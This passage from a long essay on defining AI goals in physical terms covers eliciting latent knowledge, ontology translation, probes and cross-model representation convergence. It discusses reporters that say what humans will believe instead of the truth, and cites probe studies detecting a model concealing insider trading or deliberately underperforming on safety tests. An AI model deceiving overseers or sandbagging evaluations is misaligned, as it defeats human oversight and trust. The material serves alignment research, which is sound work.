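Christiano and colleagues then looked for a way to favor the direct translator that didn't rely on the answers. One idea is to prefer the shorter reporter. The human simulator has to contain a human model of the world, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's model and the human one. But the dictionary gets longer as the two models become less alike. They imagine a predictor that works in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that has to answer how many people are in a room. As the predictor's physics goes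 from rigid bodies to molecules, then to atoms and to fields, the translation may become more complex, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the translation becomes complex enough, training will favor the simulator. The direct translator in this example is a physical definition of "person", so preferring short reporters works only if that definition is reasonably short.

Another idea is to prefer the faster reporter. This should favor the translator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through a human model from the start. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising, but even looking things up could be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, and the simulator could be fast if the training questions are easy.

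Another proposal was to penalize reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. A predictor that follows events in order would compute that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the footage looks like afterwards, so the penalty should favor an honest reporter over one that reports what people will believe. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it is. The reporter that reports what people will believe would then finish before the honest one.

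Christiano and colleagues themselves produced counterexamples to each of these proposals, and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. They also thought the physics example was not very realistic. A system might instead use higher-level concepts that people lack, and make long-term predictions with an unfamiliar theory of how ideas spread that doesn't include any individual's beliefs or desires. They worried most about messier mismatches, where the system's concepts are neither clearly higher-level nor clearly lower-level than human ones. They thought large language models might already do some of their thinking in such alien ways.

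### Whether a guaranteed method would prove too much

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a reply to Christiano and colleagues, argues that a method that always yields a trustworthy reporter would be implausibly powerful. The method would start from correct answers about an "easy set" of cases, which people can judge without error. From these it must produce a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. The reporter must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

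Because every yes is correct, the designer can add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again, training a new predictor if necessary. If the designer can always find a suitable predictor, the process can't stop before it has covered every case, though it might never get there, for instance if each round adds less than the one before. If it does cover every case, a limited set of answers to simple questions will have determined the answer in every situation, however strange.

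The write-up argues that this is implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on what people want the concept for. The organizers of a paragliding event, for example, divided the pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The organizers could reasonably have adjusted the categories in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A method that could settle all such cases would need a great deal of information about people's purposes, which a set of answers about where a diamond is doesn't contain. This argument is informal and doesn't prove that such a method is impossible.

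Several readers replied in the comments that the reporter can leave ambiguous cases unresolved. If a plan takes the diamond apart and reassembles it from the same atoms, the reporter doesn't have to decide whether it is still the same diamond. It can simply not answer yes, and the planner can choose a plan that leaves the diamond where it is. Another reader questioned the assumption that a suitable predictor is always available. This assumption becomes less plausible as the argument includes more strange cases, so it is not surprising that it leads to an odd conclusion.

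The first reply requires the reporter to recognize which cases are ambiguous. Imagine that a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth, whose molecules have the wrong handedness. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. Reflecting a dog is fatal even though moving or rotating it is harmless, and someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would have no reason to label a reflected dog differently from a moved or rotated one.

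Labels alone can't provide the first guarantee. Suppose two concepts of "healthy" agree about every dog in the easy set, but only one includes the mirror-image dog. A method that used only the labels would give the same answer about that dog whichever concept was right, so to be safe it must answer no. The same is true of any new case on which two possible concepts disagree. To say yes safely outside the easy set, the method needs other information, such as the structure of the predictor or an assumption about which concepts people tend to have. People do seem to have such information about one another. According to one comment on the write-up, they learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone has understood.

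The readers' reply is reasonable for a diamond, since many plans clearly keep it safe. It is less helpful for a goal of protecting living things. A reporter that outputs "no" in every uncertain case will avoid wrongly counting things as alive, but it will also output "no" for the organism without DNA, and the system will then leave that organism unprotected.

### Looking for concepts in trained models

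Researchers can test parts of this on real models, most simply with a linear probe. When a neural network processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen so that the sum is high when some concept applies and low when it doesn't.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built a small version of the reporter problem. They trained language models to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. They fitted probes on texts where the models answered correctly and tested them on texts with "Bob". On a scale where 0% means a probe does no better than the model's wrong answers and 100% means it does as well as the model's answers without "Bob", the best method scored 89%, and 75% when the test questions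 were also harder than the ones used to fit the probe. These probes behaved much more like direct translators than like copies of what the model said. But the researchers had put in the errors themselves and knew all the right answers.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether probes for deception still work in situations further from their training examples. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, using simple examples such as statements the model made when told to be honest or deceptive. Then they applied the probes to more realistic situations, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. Given one deceptive and one honest response, the probe scored the deceptive one higher between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on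 the dataset. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient as a robust defense.

A probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already have the concept. Arbital suggests instead having the system build its model in a language that lets people look through its categories. Diamond might be category 803,844. A designer could recognize it by its description, as a thing bonded to four similar things, or as the usual cause of pictures labeled "diamond".

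The closest thing to such a list for neural networks comes from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the features help in finding known concepts. It used 113 datasets and made the task difficult, for example by providing few examples, mislabeling some of them, or testing on data of a different kind from the training data. If the features were the model's concepts, they should have helped most under these conditions. Probes that used the features did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods brought no consistent improvement.

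Together these results suggest that a trained model often contains something close to a human concept, and that it can hold up on data quite unlike the examples used to find it. They come from models that learned from human writing, so they say little about a system that learned from sensors alone. (Whether separately trained models arrive at the same concepts is a different question, and so is whether a concept survives a deliberate search for inputs that fool it.)

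### What happens to the physical question

A goal stated through a learned model is still a function of the microstate, even though nobody wrote it in physical terms. Let o(m) be the sensor readings and the record of past actions that a microstate m contains. Let M be the trained model, which turns these into activations, and let g be a probe for "organism". The goal is then

U(m) = g(M(o(m)))

The fourth position specifies this function by training it instead of defining it. The physical question remains, because the designer can still ask whether the function's boundaries match those of the kind.

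For ordinary cases this is a large gain. A probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 is a weighted sum of about 8,000 numbers, while nobody has a condition on particles for "deceptive". The probe is short only because the model has already done most of the sorting, so a full description of the function has to include the model. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 47 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. That is too long to read, but it is well under Butterfield's billion, and a computer can use it. The model also helps with value terms such as "cruel", because it takes the place of the learner whom a definition might have to include.

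The formula is also limited because it gives the same score to any two microstates with the same readings and record of actions, however much they differ elsewhere. If a thief replaces the frog with a perfect mechanical copy while the sensors are off, U stays the same. The designer could instead apply g to the model's inferences about parts of the world it can't observe. The goal is then only as reliable as those inferences, and the designer again has to know which of the model's variables stand for frogs and which stand for their appearance.

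In the tank, the designer could tell the two candidates apart by inspecting all eight states. Nobody can list every state of a real system. Researchers can still create some cases like the last row of the table by taping up the photograph themselves and checking whether the probe's answer depends on the frog or the screen, but this tests only the tricks someone has thought of.

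## Does a goal keep its meaning when physics is revised?

A goal can also fail without any tampering, because its terms come from a theory that physicists later replace. Someone who wrote a goal in 1900 in terms of indivisible atoms would have used the best physics available, but within a few decades physicists had split atoms. The existence argument from supervenience doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that some function of the true microstate tracks a kind, while a designer can only write a function of the microstate as current theory describes it.

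### An agent that considers only atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, devised the diamond-making agent described on Arbital. The agent has unlimited computing power, so that nothing goes wrong merely because a calculation is too long. In one version its programmers know the chemistry of 1900 but no nuclear physics, and the agent works as follows:

1. It considers only hypotheses on which the universe is a huge system of classical atoms. Each atom has a type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to.
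2. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the signal from a webcam.
3. For each possible action, it counts the type-6 atoms that would be bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms under each hypothesis, and averages the counts by probability.
4. It takes the action with the highest average over some fixed period.

The true universe is not among these hypotheses. Once the webcam shows the results of nuclear physics experiments, no simple arrangement of classical atoms predicts the signal. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the world outside the simulation. Arbital leaves open what the agent would actually do, but it would have no direct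 reason to turn the carbon around it into diamond, since it treats that carbon as data in a computer.

It is tempting to call this a mistaken belief and to regard the goal itself as sound. Arbital points out that a different mistake would lead to exactly the same behavior. Suppose a second agent does consider non-atomic worlds and gives them a total probability of q, but assigns every one of them the same utility, c, whatever happens there. The expected utility of an action a is then

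EU(a) = q·c + (1 − q)·D(a)

where D(a) is the amount of diamond the agent expects from a if the world is atomic. The action doesn't affect q·c, so this agent ranks actions by D(a) alone. The first agent, for which q is zero, does the same. Even if q is 0.999999, the second agent will pass up a million tons of real diamond for the slightest increase in D(a). Giving a world zero probability therefore has the same effect as not caring what happens in it.

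So it isn't enough for the programmers to widen the range of hypotheses. If the goal still counts only type-6 atoms, it returns zero for every quantum world, however much diamond that world contains.

This weakens Tegmark's claim that goals stated purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined. The number of type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbors is a purely physical quantity, but it stays well defined for the first agent only because that agent never considers a world where the quantity is ill-defined. The agent's efforts also no longer have anything to do with diamonds. The guarantee would hold for quantities in the final theory of physics, but nobody knows which those are.

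### What a new definition decides

A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would take "carbon atom" to mean a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons. The "utility rebinding problem" is Arbital's name for the general task of making such changes.

Even this simple change raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same bonds as any other carbon atom, but it has two more neutrons than the most common kind and is heavier. The old model had no neutrons, so it can't settle the question. Defining carbon as any atom with six protons would include carbon-14, but also requiring six neutrons would exclude it.

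The stricter rule would not count carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12 and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. An atom counts toward the total only if it and its four neighbors all qualify as carbon, so the rule would leave out about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond (1 − 0.989⁵). An agent that followed it could raise its score by taking diamonds apart to replace the carbon-13.

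Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People first applied "person" to whole human beings. When scientists describe minds in terms of their parts, they find that chimpanzees have some, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but lack others, such as language in which phrases nest inside phrases. Everyone could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone who defines "person" in terms of these parts is making a judgment about that, even if they think of the definition as a technical update.

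### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc had already proposed a formula for a narrow class of models in 2011. He considered an easier solution, defining the goal by what the agent perceives, since the format of its perceptions stays the same when its model of physics changes. He rejected it because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. Some later work on agents that revise their models leaves out the problem in a similar way. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), for example, calls it reasonable to assume that an agent can always observe its own utility.

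De Blanc's models have a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A table, Tˣ, gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and another table, A, relates states to sensor readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

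The agent needs a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map can be probabilistic. If it sends s to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the utility of s is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact. He adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and tests how well each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions. For example, the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying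 the old model's table for that action, and translating the result back. The combined table, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's own table, T₁ˣ.

He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). This is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes that follow the probabilities P with a code designed for Q, and it is zero if the two match. For tables, he adds up the divergences for all the starting states. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

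Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms measure how well the old model predicts what the new one does, and the last two measure the reverse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would give the tables the wrong sizes to multiply. His description in words fits the version above.)

In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, early readers asked why he chose this asymmetric measure. Another reader thought it premature to look for any algorithm while the philosophical problems remained open. The asymmetry affects the result because the penalty is infinite if a translation rules out something that really happens, but finite if it spreads its probability over several outcomes. The method therefore favors imprecise translations over confident ones that are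 sometimes wrong.

### The corridor test

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right and can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Most people would expect it to keep aiming for the right end. De Blanc grants that aiming for one step short of the end might also be defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

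He searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and making small changes as long as they improve the result. The search got stuck in several different places, so he ran it ten times and kept the best outcome:

| New cell | Old cell it translates to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
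| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as intuition suggests.

De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but this is true only when the agent starts from the old model, where each cell returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. In the other direction, the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise almost always ends up as one of its neighbors. Some loss is unavoidable in this direction because the new model has five cells and the old one has four.

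The loss doesn't matter for this goal because the right end has its own sensor reading, which matches it across the two models. A goal of standing in the old cell 2 would translate less clearly, giving the new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 a utility of 0.503.

Colthurst (2013) raised two objections. The lesser is that an agent rarely needs to construct φ, because evidence for a new theory usually shows how the new terms relate to the old. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for working out velocities. The more serious objection is that the translated goal may not be what anyone wanted. Suppose a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each is its number. Under a finer theory, the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ assigns the first ten to 0, the next ten to 1 and so on, the agent gains nothing by moving from 10 to 19 but gains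 a whole unit by moving from 19 to 20.

A commenter replied that φ is probabilistic, so the utility need not jump. This is true in the corridor example: if the utility of each old cell were its number, the five new cells would have utilities of 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. But no term in de Blanc's sum rewards smoothness, so smooth utilities aren't guaranteed. Colthurst suggests that the designer add "meta-preferences" about how to extend a goal, such as a preference for smooth, symmetric or simple functions. A preference for simplicity would favor "six protons" over "six protons and six neutrons", but few people would decide how to treat chimpanzees on the basis of simplicity.

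*Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests another test, in which an agent accepts a new ontology only if the best choices under it are also best when projected back onto the old one. Both definitions of carbon pass this test because the old ontology has only one kind of carbon.

### From a corridor to an organism

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite-state models, and he doesn't expect it to be practical for large ones. The map for the corridor has 20 entries, one for each pair of an old cell and a new one. If the two models instead described a strip of 100 cells, with each cell live or dead, each model would have 2¹⁰⁰ states and the map would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. De Blanc also leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models divide time differently, and when a model is continuous.

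An organism also differs from a corridor cell in ways that more computing power wouldn't remove. The agent is in one cell at a time, and the goal refers to that cell. A goal about frogs covers an enormous set of world states that share no sensor reading, and de Blanc did not test whether the method still groups those states together when the physics is revised.

Because labels are required to be irrelevant, the method can also reverse a goal. Suppose the corridor contains a lamp that the agent can switch on and off but can't see, and the goal is for the lamp to be on. If φ is a good map, a second map that swaps "on" and "off" gives exactly the same value for every term in the sum, so the method can't choose between them, even though one reverses the goal. The same could happen with any difference that matters to people but doesn't affect the structure of the agent's predictions.

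*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation. Each ontology describes every possible course of events with a list of numbers, and the translation is a single linear function that turns each list in one ontology into the corresponding list in the other. If physics is revised and such a function leads from the new ontology to the old, a goal that is a weighted sum of the old numbers is also a weighted sum of the new ones, and it gives every course of events the same score as before. Such a function can exist only if the new ontology still determines every quantity in the old one.

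### When nothing is left to refer to

Tegmark imagines an AI system whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and increase church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark asks what it should do next.

De Blanc's method has no way to detect that something in the old model is missing from the new one. The probabilities in φ must add up to 1 for each new state, so every new state translates into a mixture of old states, all of which include souls. If the old model linked church attendance to salvation, the map that best preserved its predictions might well translate full churches as many souls saved, and the system would keep filling churches. A designer would want at least a warning that the translation had become meaningless.

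Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) argued that in every major change of theory, a new general theory completely replaces the old theory's ontology and changes the meanings of its terms, including some of the terms for what people observe. He was attacking Nagel's account of reduction, which assumes that the old theory's terms keep their meanings. He called the old and new theories incommensurable. As Shapere's *Incommensurability* (1998) describes the usual example, "mass" expresses concepts in Newton's physics and Einstein's that are too different to compare.

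If Feyerabend is right, no map between the two theories is a correct translation. An agent could still compute de Blanc's φ, which requires only that both models use the same sensor readings and actions. Feyerabend would accept this, since he held that a sentence counts as an observation report because of what causes an observer to produce it, whatever the sentence means. A Newtonian and an Einsteinian can therefore react to the same dial in the same way. But on his view, φ would replace the old goal with a new one that produces similar behavior in familiar situations.

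Feyerabend directed his argument at general theories such as Newton's mechanics and quantum theory, but he thought Nagel's account was fairly adequate for everyday generalizations like "all ravens are black". His argument therefore applies more strongly to a goal stated in terms of particles than to one stated in terms of ravens.

### Old theories as limits of new ones

Many philosophers of physics think Feyerabend overstated the break between theories, though he was right that the old laws rarely follow exactly from the new ones. Palacios's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of Galileo's law that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. Newton's theory contradicts this law because gravity weakens with height, but a kilometer up, the difference is only about 0.03%. Nagel replied in 1970 that a derivation can include approximations, and also rejected the claim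 that theories are incommensurable.

The momentum of a moving body shows how one theory can approach another. In Newton's physics it is mv, where m is the body's mass and v its speed. In Einstein's it is γmv, where c is the speed of light, m is now the mass the body has at rest, and

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

At 30 kilometers per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, γ exceeds 1 by five parts in a billion, so a goal that refers to the momentum of frogs would keep its meaning for any practical purpose. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, γ is 2.3, and the designer would have to decide whether the goal referred to mv or γmv. This is the carbon-14 problem again, since mv and γmv agree on everything the old theory had been tested on.

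A limit can also fail to preserve a definition taken literally. In thermodynamics, a phase transition such as boiling occurs where a certain quantity changes discontinuously. In statistical mechanics, that quantity is continuous for any finite number of molecules, so boiling in a real kettle doesn't meet the definition. Philosophers dispute how much this matters for reduction, but many point out that a large finite system behaves almost exactly as the infinite one does. An agent told to prevent phase transitions, strictly defined, would find nothing to prevent, even though water would still boil.

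Other terms have had no successor. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric. Palacios classes both theories as replaced, because the later theories account for the same observations but have no structural link to the earlier ones. A designer in 1780 had no reliable way to tell whether a term would have a successor, like momentum, or be dropped, like phlogiston.

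### Rescuing a goal

Yudkowsky proposes a principle for what people should do when this happens. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes hypothetical people who care about warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or conclude that it is made of moving particles and value those motions as they had valued warmth. Under the principle, they should choose the second response. If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the utility function.

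Arbital admits that consistency doesn't require rescuing the goal. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth and someone who cares about moving particles are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. The argument is meant for people who are still confused, and it relies on their sense that it would be foolish to end up valuing nothing. A finished program has no such sense, so an agent will rescue its goal only if its designer built it to.

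The default works best in simple cases. If people had lumped the heat of chili peppers together with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether both kinds still mattered. If they had believed that warmth was valuable because of caloric, looking for the nearest thing to caloric would lead them to the wrong thing, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests returning to the feelings they had before they adopted the false theory and connecting those to the new physics.

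In Tegmark's example, going back might mean asking why anyone cared about souls and finding a concern for people's lasting happiness. That requires information about the people who set the goal, which a function that counts souls doesn't contain. A designer who expects physics to be revised so has a reason to record the goal's purpose along with the function. A system that learned its terms from people might learn them again under the new physics, but it would still have to work out what people cared about when a term turned out to refer to nothing.

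### An agent that never changes its ontology

De Blanc assumes that the agent replaces its old model. One forum commenter has argued that an agent of this general sort never would. If its designers state its beliefs and its goal in the same ontology, it can consider only hypotheses in that ontology. New evidence will either leave it predicting poorly or, if its hypotheses are flexible enough, lead it to model the evidence in the old terms. Either way, the goal still applies without translation, but it may no longer connect with the world as the designers intended. The diamond-making agent that considers only atoms is an example.

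In the Game of Life, large blocks of cells can behave as single cells. Suppose an agent aims to increase the number of gliders and assumes the cells it observes are basic. It then discovers that each one is a block of much smaller cells that also follow the rule of Life. All its earlier predictions remain correct. But if its goal is defined in terms of basic cells, the goal now applies to any tiny gliders that carry signals inside the blocks, and the gliders the designer had in mind no longer count.

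*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes avoiding this problem by giving up utility functions over complete physical states. In a framework from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond on the table", without needing a list of all possible microstates. New physics then adds finer distinctions within events that already have values. The only requirement is that an event's value equal the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts.

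That requirement is too weak to settle cases like carbon-14. Suppose a diamond has a value of 10, and one diamond in a hundred turns out to be a new sort. The agent could value both sorts at 10, or it could value the familiar sort at 10.1 and the new sort at 0.1, since 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 also equals 10. A reviewer of the proposal agreed that ontology is a real problem but thought the framework offered at best a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events or how their values change with evidence. The reviewer preferred a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but restricts which ones an agent can have.

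### A goal written in today's physics

Physicists know that their current theories are not final. The Standard Model, which covers all known particles, leaves out gravity. Castellani writes in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* that physicists now regard the model as the low-energy limit of a deeper theory, which may not be a theory of fields.

Any deeper theory has to reproduce the successful predictions of the present one, including those about nuclei and electrons at the energies found in a pond. If the designer writes the goal for whatever behaves like nuclei and electrons under those conditions, limiting relations between the theories give good reason to expect the goal to survive. The designer has to specify how closely something must behave like a nucleus to count, as with Lewis's "near enough". If the goal instead refers to quantum fields as the basic contents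 of the world, and the agent considers only worlds made of them, the goal can fail as the atomic version did. The agent could conclude that a vast computer made of quantum fields is simulating the deeper physics, and try to protect frogs outside the simulation.

The physicist Don Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, questions whether the physics of everyday conditions is as settled as this suggests. He notes that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether known physics fully describes conscious beings. This doesn't show that known physics fails to describe them fully, and physicists have found no sign of new forces at ordinary energies. But a goal about experiences depends more on the assumption that known physics fully describes conscious beings than a goal about diamonds does.

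Wentworth and Lorell proved their guarantee for natural latents on the assumption that both models make the same predictions. A new physical theory usually makes some different predictions, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes of physics in general, but it does apply where the old and new theories agree.

An agent may also change how it represents the world before it discovers any new physics. Arbital points out that a realistic agent would not track every atom. It would think in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A goal written in terms of the old representation would then need to be translated into the new one.

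## Do different observers find the same kinds?

A designer could try to specify organisms by pointing to some examples and adding "and everything else of that kind". The goal then also has to describe the designer's senses, needs or education if the grouping depends on them, but not if the world itself fixes which things belong together.

### Grue and natural properties

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that examples alone can't settle which grouping is meant. Suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the first day of 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which conflict about any emerald that nobody examines before 2040. Each choice of date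 gives another rival, so any set of examples fits endlessly many groupings.

Whether a term's definition mentions a date depends on which terms a speaker starts with. Grue looks suspicious to us because its definition mentions one, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2040, otherwise green) would define green as "grue if examined before 2040, otherwise bleen". Goodman answered that people should trust "green" because it has a longer record in past predictions. On that view, the right grouping depends on a community's history, and a goal would have to refer to that history.

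Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The perfectly natural ones are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer a property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. If people's use of a word fits several properties equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. On this view, "green" doesn't mean grue, even if people's use of the word so far fits both.

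A designer could use Lewis's rule to extend a few examples to a whole kind, but the rule measures naturalness by the length of a physical definition, and nobody has one for "organism". The rule could also select the wrong kind. If the examples are frogs, oaks and bacteria, "thing made of working cells that contain DNA" fits them all. If that kind has a shorter physical definition than "organism", the rule favors it and excludes any organism without DNA.

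If Lewis was right that the world favors some groupings, learners with different starting points should tend to arrive at the same ones. Nobody can observe directly whether he was right, but researchers can partly test that prediction on neural networks.

### Measuring agreement between models

*Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks improve, their internal representations approach a single statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from.

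Comparing two networks' activations number by number is meaningless, because each network has its own arbitrary coordinates. Huh and colleagues compared neighbors instead:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and record the activations.
3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. Do the same for its caption.
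4. Count how many of the ten items appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the pairs.

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes an experiment on five vision models and 11 language models in which similarity rose steadily as the models became more powerful. Two models that always agree have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated models score about 0.01.

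### What later tests found

The scores were low and depended on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on the original 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbors out of ten. When they searched for neighbors among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so having more items to choose from doesn't by itself explain the fall.

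In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, a vision model may choose a car in the same pose, while a language model may choose a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors, agreement held steady as the collection grew. The models share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

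The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models also weakened. Across 55 language models, agreement leveled off for recent systems when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The rise partly continued when ability was measured by older methods, which are closer to predicting the next word.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a different flaw. Some measures that compare the overall shape of two sets of activations give larger networks higher scores even when the data are pure noise. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level that the shuffled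 data produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall shape, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbors.

Agreement about neighbors held in one test and collapsed in the other, but the two results are compatible. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbors out of 1,024, about 1% of the collection, and Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement in that range. Both results support shared broad categories, so a designer could reasonably expect a vision model and a language model to separate frogs from cars. The evidence is much weaker that the models would agree on finer questions, such as whether a mechanical copy of a frog belongs with the frogs.

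### Models of matter

Models of atoms bear more directly on physical kinds. One such model, an interatomic potential, uses the types and positions of atoms to predict their total energy and the force on each atom. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations rather than human writing.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take 3D coordinates as input, and others take molecules written as text. Representations in these two types of model were more alike than those in the best-matched language and vision models. As interatomic potentials got better at predicting energy, their activations became more like those of the best model.

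The same study gives two reasons not to treat agreement between models as evidence, by itself, that they have found something real. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than models with the same design but different data. On large molecules unlike anything in their training, nearly all the models did badly and yet encoded almost the same information, because they all missed the same features.

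Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, described each atom's surroundings by how similar they were to 100 reference cases, which put seven potentials into common coordinates. All seven then grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine in order. A model with random weights showed no such pattern. (The potentials receive each atom's element as input, so they had to learn how elements resemble one another but not that there are elements.)

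Agreement between the models about close neighbors stayed below 0.38. Agreement was also low about what distinguishes two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, which contain the same atoms in different arrangements. The other six models scored between 0.14 and 0.47 against the reference model, where 1 is full agreement. This is a bad sign for a goal about living things, because a frog that has just died contains the same atoms as when it was alive.

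Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) report a less favorable result in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They tried to reconstruct one model's activations from another's with a single linear formula. Across four models, the average error was 0.66, where 0 is perfect, which leaves roughly 44% of the variation unexplained (0.66²). For models with the same design but different training data, the error was only 0.31, which suggests that design matters more than Edamadaka and colleagues found for familiar materials. Chorna and colleagues note that training constrains activations only weakly, since a model could store the energy in one number and unrelated details in the rest. A designer who needs the models to share only one kind can tolerate much disagreement about everything else.

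### Comparisons with brains

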